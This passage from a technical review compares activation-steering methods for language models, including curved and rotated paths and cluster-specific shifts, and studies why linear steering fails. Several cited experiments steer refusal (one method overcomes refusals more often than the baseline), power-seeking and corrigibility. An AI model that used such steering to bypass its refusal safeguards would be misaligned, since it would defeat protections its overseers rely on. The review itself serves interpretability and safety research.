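| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 29% |
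| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 42% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 100% |

The last column shows why this isn't a clear refutation. On weekdays and letters, both paths usually failed to produce the target, even at the target's centroid. On months and ages they succeeded, but the target got only about 13% of the probability. The energy doesn't depend on whether the model reaches the target, so a path of any shape can have low energy if it barely changes the output.

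The paper attributes the result to the restriction to 64 components. This is plausible for weekdays, because this version used 1,029 prompts with many paraphrases, and 64 components would miss more of the variation among them. But the original manifold paths had the same restriction and worked on ages as well, so the change of model may also matter. The missing experiment is to run both paths through the original model with the same part of the activation replaced.

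### Smooth near the output, stepped further back

Even on the curve, equal steps don't always have equal effects. Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of weekday curve but steered at layer 2, at the token that names the day. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering along the curve at layer 28, near the output, gave a much smoother response.

A tiny movement along the curve at layer 2 changed the activation near the end of the model more at points between days than at the days themselves, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it develops inside the network and not only in the final choice of a word.

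Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation there turns almost directly into a gradual change in the probabilities. The smooth result at that layer therefore doesn't show that the model has a meaningful state halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues take the low sensitivity around each day as a sign that the seven days are separate states, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

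The choice of layer therefore matters as much for steering as the choice of path. Following the curve at an early layer goes through the days in the right order, but half a step won't necessarily have half the effect.

### What counts as natural?

The energy measures distance from a fitted curve, and some natural outputs aren't on that curve. If a prompt says that a flight leaves on Monday half the time and on Thursday otherwise, the sensible prediction is 50% for each. The weekday curve passes only through average answers to questions with one correct day, so it doesn't include this distribution, and a model that gave the sensible answer would get a high energy.

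Gupta and colleagues found that prompts that are vague about the day move activations towards the centre of the circle. In the flat toy model, the straight line from Monday to Thursday also starts by heading mostly towards the centre. A quarter of the way along, the activation has lost almost half its length but has turned by only 12°, less than a quarter of the angle to Tuesday. The first part of a straight path may therefore affect later layers in the same way as growing uncertainty about whether the day is Monday. This is only a suggestion, because the vague prompts and the steering experiments used different sentences and different tokens.

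The endpoints may not be natural activations either, since both are averages. Most of these experiments also replace the prompt's activation, or the main part of it, with a point on the path. Among the direct comparisons of straight and curved paths here, only the number experiment adds a vector to each prompt's own activation, as ordinary steering does.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which the concept is also the answer, so one token is enough to see whether steering worked. They leave refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and outputs longer than one token to future work. To run the same test on sycophancy, a researcher would first have to find out what lies between a sycophantic answer and an honest one.

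## Do methods that bend the path or preserve length work better?

The comparisons by Wurgaft and colleagues cover concepts with a known order, such as the days of the week. Other researchers have tested more flexible alternatives to h + αv on ordinary steering targets, including sentiment, refusal and power-seeking. Their methods rotate the activation without changing its length, move it in curved coordinates, or choose a different shift for each region of activation space. Most still compute a difference of means but apply it differently.

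### Moving along an arc

In 2016 Tom White, who also made the smile vector, proposed *spherical interpolation* for image generators. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones. Spherical interpolation follows an arc around zero instead:

h(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] h₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] h₁

where θ is the angle between h₀ and h₁. Halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the straight line is at (5, 5), which has a length of 7.1. The arc is at (7.1, 7.1), which has a length of 10.

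This matters for image generators because their training uses random vectors whose lengths hardly vary. A vector of 100 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, almost always has a length between 8 and 12. Two such vectors are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of the line between them has a length of about 7, which almost never occurs in training.

The argument carries over only partly to language models, because their activations share a large offset. Suppose the offset is (40, 0, 0) and a concept lies on a circle of radius 3 around it. Halfway between the opposite points (40, 3, 0) and (40, −3, 0), the straight line is at (40, 0, 0) and the length-preserving arc is at about (40.1, 0, 0), so both pass at or near the center of the circle. Preserving an activation's length therefore doesn't keep it on a curve such as the circle of weekdays.

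### Addition changes angle and length together

Let v point along the first axis, and add αv = (9, 0) to three activations:

| Activation | Length | Angle to v | After addition | New length | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 53° | (15, 8) | 17 | 28° |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 53° | (39, 40) | 56 | 46° |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 127° | (3, 8) | 8.5 | 69° |

Adding the same vector turns the first activation by 25° and the second, which is five times as long, by 7°. It lengthens both but shortens the third, which initially points away from v. So the coefficient α alone does not determine the new angle or length.

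The next layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the activation's length doesn't affect what that layer computes. But the layer adds its contribution to the unrescaled stream, so lengthening the activation makes the change of direction harder for later layers to undo. A contribution of length 5 at right angles to the stream turns it by 27° if the stream has length 10, and by 16° if it has length 17.

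### Rotating to a chosen angle

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that rescaling makes direction the natural thing to control. Their method rotates the part of each activation that lies in a fixed plane:

h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, Ph is the part of h inside it, and θ is the target angle. If b₁ and b₂ point along the first two coordinate axes, the activation (3, 4, 12) has length 5 inside the plane and 13 overall. Steering to θ = 0° gives (5, 0, 12) and steering to 90° gives (0, 5, 12), both of which still have length 13.

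For refusal, b₁ comes from a difference of means between 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. Vu and Nguyen compute this vector at each of two points in every layer and keep the one most similar to the rest. The other axis comes from the main direction in which these vectors vary across layers. The method therefore needs about as much data as ordinary steering. The later method *Selective Steering* (2026) applies the same rotation only in selected layers.

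Unlike addition, this rotation replaces an activation's original angle in the plane with θ. In two 3-billion-parameter models, rotating every activation often produced incoherent text, including refusals in other languages. An adaptive version that rotates only activations already pointing partly along b₁ avoided most of this incoherence.

The researchers tuned both addition and the adaptive version of rotation, then compared them on 104 held-out requests. Across six models and three measures of refusal or harmfulness, the two methods tied in 16 of 18 comparisons. Rotation was ahead in the other two, by one request and by two. A near tie is expected because both methods worked in the plane that contains h and v for this test, and addition followed by rescaling is a rotation in that plane.

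An angle has a fixed range and means the same thing at every layer, while addition needs a coefficient suited to each layer's activation length. Vu and Nguyen found addition slower to tune for this reason. They also found that their fixed plane gave steadier text than the plane through h and v. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is, peaked at 15.7 in the fixed plane and 62.2 in the other. But they rotated activations in both planes, so this result doesn't compare rotation with addition. The peaks also cover the whole circle, including angles that nobody would choose.

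### Does an activation's length matter?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects of addition in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They write an activation of length r as

h = r(cs + √(1 − c²) u)

where s is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, c is the cosine of the angle between h and s, and u is a unit vector at right angles to s. The number c measures how strongly the activation points towards the concept. They then compared six ways of steering, all with the same s, computed from 256 pairs of examples:

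| Method | Steered activation | Keeps length | Same angle for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αs | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | r(h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with α set for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) u) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed turn | h turned towards s by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical steering | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

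Here γ is the target value of c, and β sets the new length. The spherical steering formula comes from You and colleagues (2026).

Activations vary too much in length to lie on a sphere. Three quarters of the way through the model, the standard deviation of their length for generated tokens was 11% to 16% of the mean in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma-2-9B, and 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

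Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment to test whether an activation's length carries information about these concepts. Rescaling every activation to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, close to guessing. The result held even in Gemma, where lengths at the last prompt token varied far more than in the other six models (a standard deviation of 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9%).

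This is consistent with Olah's claim that the length of a feature's vector represents its intensity. A feature is one part of the activation, so strengthening it while the rest stays the same also turns the whole activation towards the feature's direction.

Length did affect the quality of the text. At the same large angle, spherical steering damaged the model much more than matched addition did. In the first example above, matched addition moves (6, 8) to (15, 8), while spherical steering to the same angle gives (8.8, 4.7). If the second number represents everything else in the activation, keeping the length fixed cuts it by 41%, which may explain the extra damage.

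The experiment with β isolates this effect. Perplexity measures how badly the steered model predicts Wikipedia text, as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity. The task score is the average change on the concept datasets, in percentage points.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task score, β = 1 | Task score, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
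| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At γ = 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity is still 84 times its normal level, so the model is still broken. At γ = 0.3, which already gives most of the task gain, length makes almost no difference. Users who avoid extreme strengths can therefore mostly ignore length.

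Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the concept. But if every token has the same β, the next layer receives exactly the same rescaled input as before, so the difference can arise only afterwards, when the layers add their contributions to a longer stream. A simpler explanation is that the longer stream weakens later layers' responses to an unusual input, though the experiments don't test this.

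Increasing β also moves spherical steering back toward addition. For an activation at right angles to s, matched addition with γ = 0.7 multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − 0.7²) = 1.40. The largest β in the sweep, 1.2, was the closest to this value and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs, so at large angles the results support the length change that addition already produces.

This account doesn't fit well with the finding that ordinary addition and rescaled addition performed almost the same, although they also differ only in length. Both methods turn different tokens by different angles, which may matter more than length. Like rescaled addition, the fixed turn preserves length, but it caused much higher perplexity at large strengths.

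### Steering in curved coordinates

Suppose a toy model's activations lie on the curve (t, t²), and we want to move halfway from (0, 0) to (2, 4). Moving halfway along a straight line gives (1, 2), which is off the curve. Moving halfway in t gives (1, 1), which is on it. An activation that starts slightly off the curve, such as (0, 0.5), can stay 0.5 above it and end at (1, 1.5).

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply this idea to real activations:

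h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The function φ computes the curved coordinates, φ⁻¹ approximately converts them back, and z is the difference between the class means in those coordinates, rescaled to length 1. The term in square brackets adds back what the conversion loses, so α = 0 leaves h unchanged.

The coordinates come from *kernel PCA*, which finds the main directions of variation after replacing the dot product x · y with (x · y + c)^p, where c is a constant and p is 2 or 3. This is equivalent to running PCA on the original numbers together with products of two or three of them. With p = 1, the method reduces to linear steering within the leading principal components. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait to fit the coordinates, far more than the few hundred examples in the standard datasets.

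The tests used two small models. For multiple-choice questions, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. For open text, it gives the increase in another model's rating of the trait on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Target | Llama 1B, Curveball | Llama 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice* | | | | |
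| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| *Open text* | | | | |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On open text, linear steering did better in four comparisons, Curveball did better in three, and one was a tie. The two formats tested different traits, so we can't tell whether the format or the traits caused the difference.

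The linear results for Phi are also odd, because steering barely changed its multiple-choice answers but raised its ratings on open text by 61 to 90 points. Since the same kind of vector can move this model, the range of coefficients may have been too small for the multiple-choice behaviours. Both methods multiply a unit vector by α, but in different coordinates, so the same α doesn't move the activation equally far in each.

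Raval and colleagues attribute their gains to curvature. To measure it, they trained networks to compress activations into short codes, then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their codes. They took ratios other than 1 as evidence that the space is not flat. But the ratio also depends on scale, because the path is measured in activation units and the straight line in code units. For example, if the network reconstructs each activation by doubling its code, the ratio is 2 even though the space is flat.

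Another test used artificial data on spheres of adjustable curvature. Curveball's advantage grew with curvature, and at high curvature its points stayed about three times closer to the data than linear steering's. However, the more curved spheres were also smaller, while the range of α stayed the same. Relative to the sphere's size, the same step was 200 times longer on the most curved sphere than on the flattest, so some of linear steering's failures at high curvature may be due to steps that were too long.

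Kernel PCA also adds computation for every generated token, and Raval and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

### Learning the geometry from the outputs

Manifold steering needs labelled centroids and their order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes both requirements by training an encoder, a network that turns each activation into a short code. Training makes the distance between two codes match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the same two prompts. The method then looks for the shortest path under the metric

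G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

where J(h) gives the rate at which the code changes with the activation. This is a cheap substitute for the pullback metric, which requires derivatives through the rest of the language model.

The user must still supply a list of the concept's tokens, such as the seven weekdays, and about 1,000 prompts. The start and end points in the tests also came from labelled centroids, so the method learns only the path between them without labels.

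Here are the results in the four counting tasks, next to the better of the straight line and the spline:

| Task | Values | Energy, learned path | Energy, better baseline | Target probability, learned path | Target probability, baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.0085 | 0.1011 | 20% | 5% |
| Months | 12 | 0.0456 | 0.1116 | 47% | 13% |
| Letters | 22 | 0.0352 | 0.0232 | 7% | 6% |
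| Ages | 91 | 0.5308 | 0.1882 | 79% | 14% |

The learned path gave more natural outputs for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. The paper attributes this to the learned geometry diverging further from the model's own output geometry as the number of classes grows, though too little training could also be responsible. On ages, the learned path reached the target but passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline. Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight lines also skip intermediate values.

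The comparison is also uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation while the baselines replace only 64 principal components. This difference affects the target probabilities. Every path ends at the same target centroid, where the route has no effect on the output, so the learned path's higher probability there can't come from a better route.

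The paper also reports results for encoders that worked in the same 64 dimensions as the baselines. In all 22 runs, their paths did no better than the straight line. The experiments lack a control that follows a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions. Without it, the gains on weekdays and months are weak evidence for the learned geometry.

On the weekdays task, the encoder's paths differed from those under the exact pullback metric by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, which suggests that the substitute is accurate for that task. But the paths would also agree this closely if both searches had stayed near the straight line, which is another reason to run the control.

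### A different shift for each region

A single average can hide differences between groups of examples. Suppose the activations without a property form clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 10), and those with it form clusters at (4, 0) and (0, 14). The overall difference of means is (2, 2). Adding it to (0, 0) gives (2, 2), which is 2.8 from the nearest target cluster. Shifting the first cluster by (4, 0) and the second by (0, 4) would move both exactly onto target clusters.

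Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, compute such shifts automatically. They divide each set of activations into K clusters, with centroids aᵢ for the source set and bⱼ for the target set. They then match the clusters by *optimal transport*, which looks for the pairing that moves the activations the least. The result is a weight Pᵢⱼ for each pair. The shift for a new activation h is a weighted average:

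h′ = h + α · Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ)(bⱼ − aᵢ) / Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ)

where k(h, aᵢ) = exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) gives nearby clusters more weight. With one cluster in each set, this is the ordinary difference of means.

The method needs no more examples than the baseline, and the main tests used the same data for both. In these tests, the new method overcame refusals more often than the baseline in all seven models, by 1 to 7 percentage points. A gain of 7 points is seven of the 104 test prompts, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single result. Both methods lowered general ability by about 5 to 20 points compared with no steering, and differed from each other by less than one point, so the new method improves control without removing the main side effect. Abdullaev and colleagues also report less toxic text in a separate test, without higher perplexity.

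The gains may be small because the shifts differ little in practice. σ² is commonly set to the median squared distance from h to the centroids. If all the squared distances are within 10% of that median, the factor k is at most about 11% larger for the nearest cluster than for the farthest, so every activation gets nearly the average shift. Distances in high-dimensional spaces are often this similar.

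### Were the comparisons fair?

The main weakness of these comparisons is tuning. Vu and Nguyen tuned both addition and rotation and found almost no difference in control. Aparin and Gaintseva matched the methods' average angle, which is fair to each, but always steered three quarters of the way through the model. Raj's search found that the best layers for addition in 32-layer models were between 11 and 16, well before layer 24, which Aparin and Gaintseva used in two such models. Raval and colleagues chose layers where the two classes were easiest to separate, which may not be where adding a vector has the most effect.

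The choice of tasks matters most for *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, which tested only ordered concepts with one-token answers. These tasks are useful for studying paths, but results on them don't show whether a curved path helps with sentiment or honesty. The other comparisons used common steering targets rather than tasks chosen for their curvature.

These methods produce small or inconsistent gains in generated text. Spherical steering gave the highest task scores in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, where three of the four datasets involved generated text, but matched addition preserved general ability better at high strengths. Curveball improved Phi's results on average but worsened Llama's. The region-specific shifts gave the most consistent improvement, though mainly on refusal.

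Building the vector from better examples can improve the baseline by more than this. Ye and colleagues raised success by 14 to 26 percentage points by replacing ordinary contrasting prompts with closely matched ones, while still steering with h + αv. The tasks were different, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, a new steering formula should have to beat addition with a carefully built vector, at a layer and coefficient chosen for free text, when both methods lose the same amount of general ability. None of these comparisons meets all of those conditions.

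## How reliable is linear steering, and does geometry explain its failures?

Most steering results are averages over many prompts, and an average can improve while many individual answers get worse. Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues were the first to study this problem systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024).

### Answers that move the wrong way

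They tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model. Most of the questions came from a collection that a language model had written, with 1,000 questions on each behaviour, such as seeking power or accepting a change of goals. One of the two answers to each question shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues measured how strongly the model leaned towards that answer by

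m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is a token's score before the softmax. This difference equals the log-odds of y₊ against y₋. A linear response would therefore shift m equally for every question.

The researchers varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the slope of m. In every dataset the slope differed widely between questions, and for some it was negative, so steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets this happened for almost half the questions.

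Part of the variation depended on which letter stood for the target answer. In a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals, the vector worked better when the target answer was B, and in one about self-awareness, the vector worked better when the target was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. These differences appeared even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors.

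A modest bias of this kind can reverse many answers. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the target answer by 0.5 but also raises the log-odds of B over A by 1. The target's log-odds then rise by 1.5 when the target is B and fall by 0.5 when it is A. If the targets are split evenly between A and B, the average shift is still 0.5, but half the questions move the wrong way. Balancing may fail to prevent this because the vector is computed at the token that contains the answer but added at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered.

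The letters and words explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama were usually hard to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77), so the cause is more likely to be the questions, or something the two models share, than a quirk of one model.

### What predicts a failure?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict where steering fails. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model. They computed each vector from 250 pairs of examples at layer 13, added it with a coefficient of 1, and measured the change in m on 500 other questions.

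About a third of the answers moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. The researchers also tried seven ways of writing the prompts that supply the vector, with and without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. All seven shifted the answers in the right direction on average, and none was clearly best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 thesis by Joschka Braun that extends this work, gives the ranges across the seven:

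| Datasets | Answers that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 29–43% |
| Six most steerable | 9.5–22.5% |
| Six least steerable | About half |

In the six most steerable datasets, steering shifted m by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the target answer by 8 to 23. Steering can therefore have a strong average effect and still push one answer in ten the wrong way.

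Two measurements on the training examples predicted which datasets would steer well. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples. It is high when all the pairs differ in roughly the same direction. *Discriminability* measures how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √[(s₊² + s₋²)/2]

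Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two sets along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If both sets are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means sorts 69% of examples correctly when d′ is 1, and 98% when d′ is 4. When either measurement was higher, shifts were larger and fewer answers moved the wrong way.

A researcher can therefore check a set of examples before steering. But low agreement is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when the concept has a single straight direction. Suppose every pair differs by the same vector f plus noise at right angles to f, such as the effects of different wording. If the noise is 3.9 times as long as f, each difference has a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with f, but the noise still averages out over many pairs and leaves f.

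The thesis also compared the lengths of the individual differences with the length of the steering vector. If every difference has the same length ℓ, and c is their average cosine similarity with the steering vector v, then

‖v‖² = average of (difference · v) = cℓ‖v‖, so ‖v‖ = cℓ

A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. By this formula, these ratios give average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25. The vectors for the least steerable behaviours were therefore much shorter, so a coefficient of 1 moved the activations less. This may explain some of the difference in effect size, though a shorter vector alone wouldn't reverse a small shift.

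The failures are unlikely to come from using too few examples. For most datasets, a steering vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs, and Braun used 250 pairs.

Steering doesn't seem to become more reliable when the activation differences between paired prompts agree more closely in direction. Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely, so ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector. But these vectors steered no better than vectors from prompts without instructions. One likely reason is that every pair uses the same two contrasting instructions, which makes the differences similar whether or not they capture the behaviour.

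Braun concludes that behaviours that steer unreliably probably lack a good linear approximation in the model, and that better training data is unlikely to fix this. He acknowledges that his evidence is correlational and comes from one model. Braun also found that linear classifiers separated the two sets of activations almost completely, even for the least steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence for a usable direction, because he scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them, and the activations had 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of examples.

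### Prompting steers better

These experiments compare two fixed answers, but most users of steering want to change free-form text. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also points out that researchers usually test each method on its own datasets, which makes methods hard to compare. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a shared test with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, every method received 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't.

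For steering, another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept, on whether it followed the instruction, and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does one that repeats the concept but ignores the question. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions, and tested that strength on five others.

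They also tested how well each method detects a concept. Here the score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
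| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A direction that reliably detects a concept can still be poor at steering a model toward it. The difference of means, the classifier and ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well (no statistically significant difference), but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. When Wu and colleagues chose sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

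Prompting also gained far more from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to almost 1.1 on Gemma-2-9B, while difference-in-means steering scored below 0.33 at every layer tested. Steering did better at the earlier of the two layers in both models, so a full search over layers might raise its score, but that score would have to more than triple to match prompting on the larger model.

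### Side effects

*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of steering for safety-related behaviours. It tested five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, targeting bias, harmful answers and hallucination, and checked for changes in other behaviours, including sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

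effectiveness = (y_steered − y) / (1 − y)

where y is the score before steering. A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The measure is harsh near the top of the scale, where a fall from 95% to 90% counts as −1. A separate measure, which they call *entanglement*, records how much the untargeted behaviours change.

No method was best for every model and target. Success and side effects both depended on the combination of method, model and target, and some combinations could cause severe side effects. For most methods, the researchers had already discarded directions that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set limit, so this kind of check doesn't catch every side effect.

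Some of the differences between models may come from scale, because Siu and colleagues rescaled every direction to a standard length and, for methods with a coefficient, tried the same whole-number values from −3 to 3 in both models.

### Is flat space to blame?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that linear steering causes brittleness, incoherence and side effects because it assumes a flat geometry while the model's representations have a curved one, not because steering is inherently difficult.

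The cited works document the failures but do little to show that geometry causes them. Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to answer letters, and Wu and colleagues compared methods without measuring curvature. Bigelow and colleagues found that a linear formula predicted their results very well within a limited range of coefficients.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences in how well they worked. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers and doesn't add a concept vector. Function vectors are closer to difference-in-means steering, but they target tasks rather than traits such as honesty.

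The path experiments show that points between two averages can produce unnatural outputs. The multiple-choice studies test a different kind of failure, in which adding the same vector to many different activations moves some answers the wrong way. Curvature could cause this failure as well, because the direction that increases a concept changes from place to place on a curve. But at least five other explanations fit many of the same observations.

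If steering fails because the example sets differ in something besides the concept, failures should depend on that extra property, and matching the sets more closely should reduce them. Tan and colleagues tested this dependence for one such property, the answer letter, and found a large effect in some datasets. If curvature is responsible, failures should depend on where an activation starts, even when the examples are well matched.

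AxBench has a more obvious confound. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote those without it. The two sets were also written in response to different instructions, and sets for programming concepts contained far more code than their contrast sets. The difference of means therefore includes differences in author and subject matter. Recomputing the vectors from texts that one model wrote in response to the same instructions would show how much of the low score comes from the examples.

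Steering may fail because the vector was read from a poor token position. A researcher can test this by changing only where the vector is read and keeping the steering method the same. The model's geometry stays the same, so any improvement must come from the vector. Ye and colleagues did this for free text and more than doubled the success rate by reading the last token of the prompt instead of averaging over a finished answer.

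Braun and colleagues also varied the reading position, since only some of their prompts included an answer, but found no consistent benefit. They kept the layer and coefficient fixed and tested choices between two answers instead of free text, whereas Ye and colleagues searched for the best settings for each vector. Both results can therefore be right, but Ye's gains are some evidence that better training data can help.

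Steering may fail because the coefficient is too large. Reducing the coefficient doesn't separate this explanation from curvature, because a smaller step also stays closer to a curve. A better test compares steps of equal length along the line, along a fitted curve and in random directions. If all three damage the text to a similar degree, step size is the better explanation. If only the step along the curve avoids the damage, curvature is. Researchers have run parts of this test, including random controls and curved paths, but their comparisons on ordinary steering targets didn't use steps of equal length.

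In AxBench, larger coefficients made the model worse at following instructions under every method. We would expect this if strong steering overrides the prompt, whatever the geometry of the space. But large coefficients probably don't explain the reversed answers, because the overall pattern of steerable and unsteerable behaviours stayed much the same when Tan and colleagues changed the range of coefficients. They also repeated the layer search on the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer was almost always the one they had used.

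A concept may not have a single direction. The word "sycophancy", for example, may cover flattery, agreement on politics and giving in to pressure, each with its own direction. In that case, the differences between pairs of examples should fall into groups, with good agreement in direction inside each group. If the concept instead follows a curve, the differences should turn gradually as the level of the concept changes. Directional agreement alone can't distinguish these two cases. Tan and colleagues raise the possibility that some unsteerable behaviours are really several behaviours, but leave it to future work.

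Steering may also fail because the difference of means is a weak estimator of the steering vector. To test this, we can keep the formula h + αv and replace only v. If steering then works, the straight line wasn't the obstacle. AxBench includes this comparison because ReFT-r1 also adds a multiple of a fixed vector, but learns that vector by training. Both methods use vectors of length 1, the same layers and the same training texts. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 and the difference of means scored 0.239, so the trained vector closed almost half of the gap to prompting. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, it closed more than four fifths of the gap, scoring 0.633 against 0.698 for prompting.

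Training a vector doesn't always help. Another trained vector in AxBench had the lowest steering score, 0.026, and the researchers report that it was hard to use once they fixed its length at 1. But one trained vector that steers well is enough to show that much of the baseline's poor performance comes from the choice of vector. Curvature could still explain part of the remaining gap, especially on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting stayed far ahead.

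### Looking for curvature directly

Testing a steering vector in a new context gives some evidence about curvature. Tan and colleagues note that success on prompts like those used to build the vector shows only *local* linearity, which any smooth function has over a small enough region. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that the same direction works everywhere.

They therefore built vectors with one set of instructions and used them with another, such as a user message telling the model to show the opposite behaviour. Datasets that steered well in the original setting usually steered well in the new one, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The vectors were somewhat weaker on average in the new setting. They also tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered answers more, but this relationship was weak, with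 correlations of −0.26 and −0.46.

A gently curved space would produce this pattern, but so would a vector that included accidental features of the original prompts. Either way, the results don't suggest that directions change completely from one context to another.

A more direct test would use the gradient g of m with respect to the activation. A small positive coefficient moves an answer the wrong way when g · v is negative. A researcher could compute g · v for every question in the existing datasets and check what its sign depends on. If the sign depends on the answer letter, the bias that Tan and colleagues found is responsible. If the direction of g changes gradually with the activations, one fixed steering direction can't suit every prompt.

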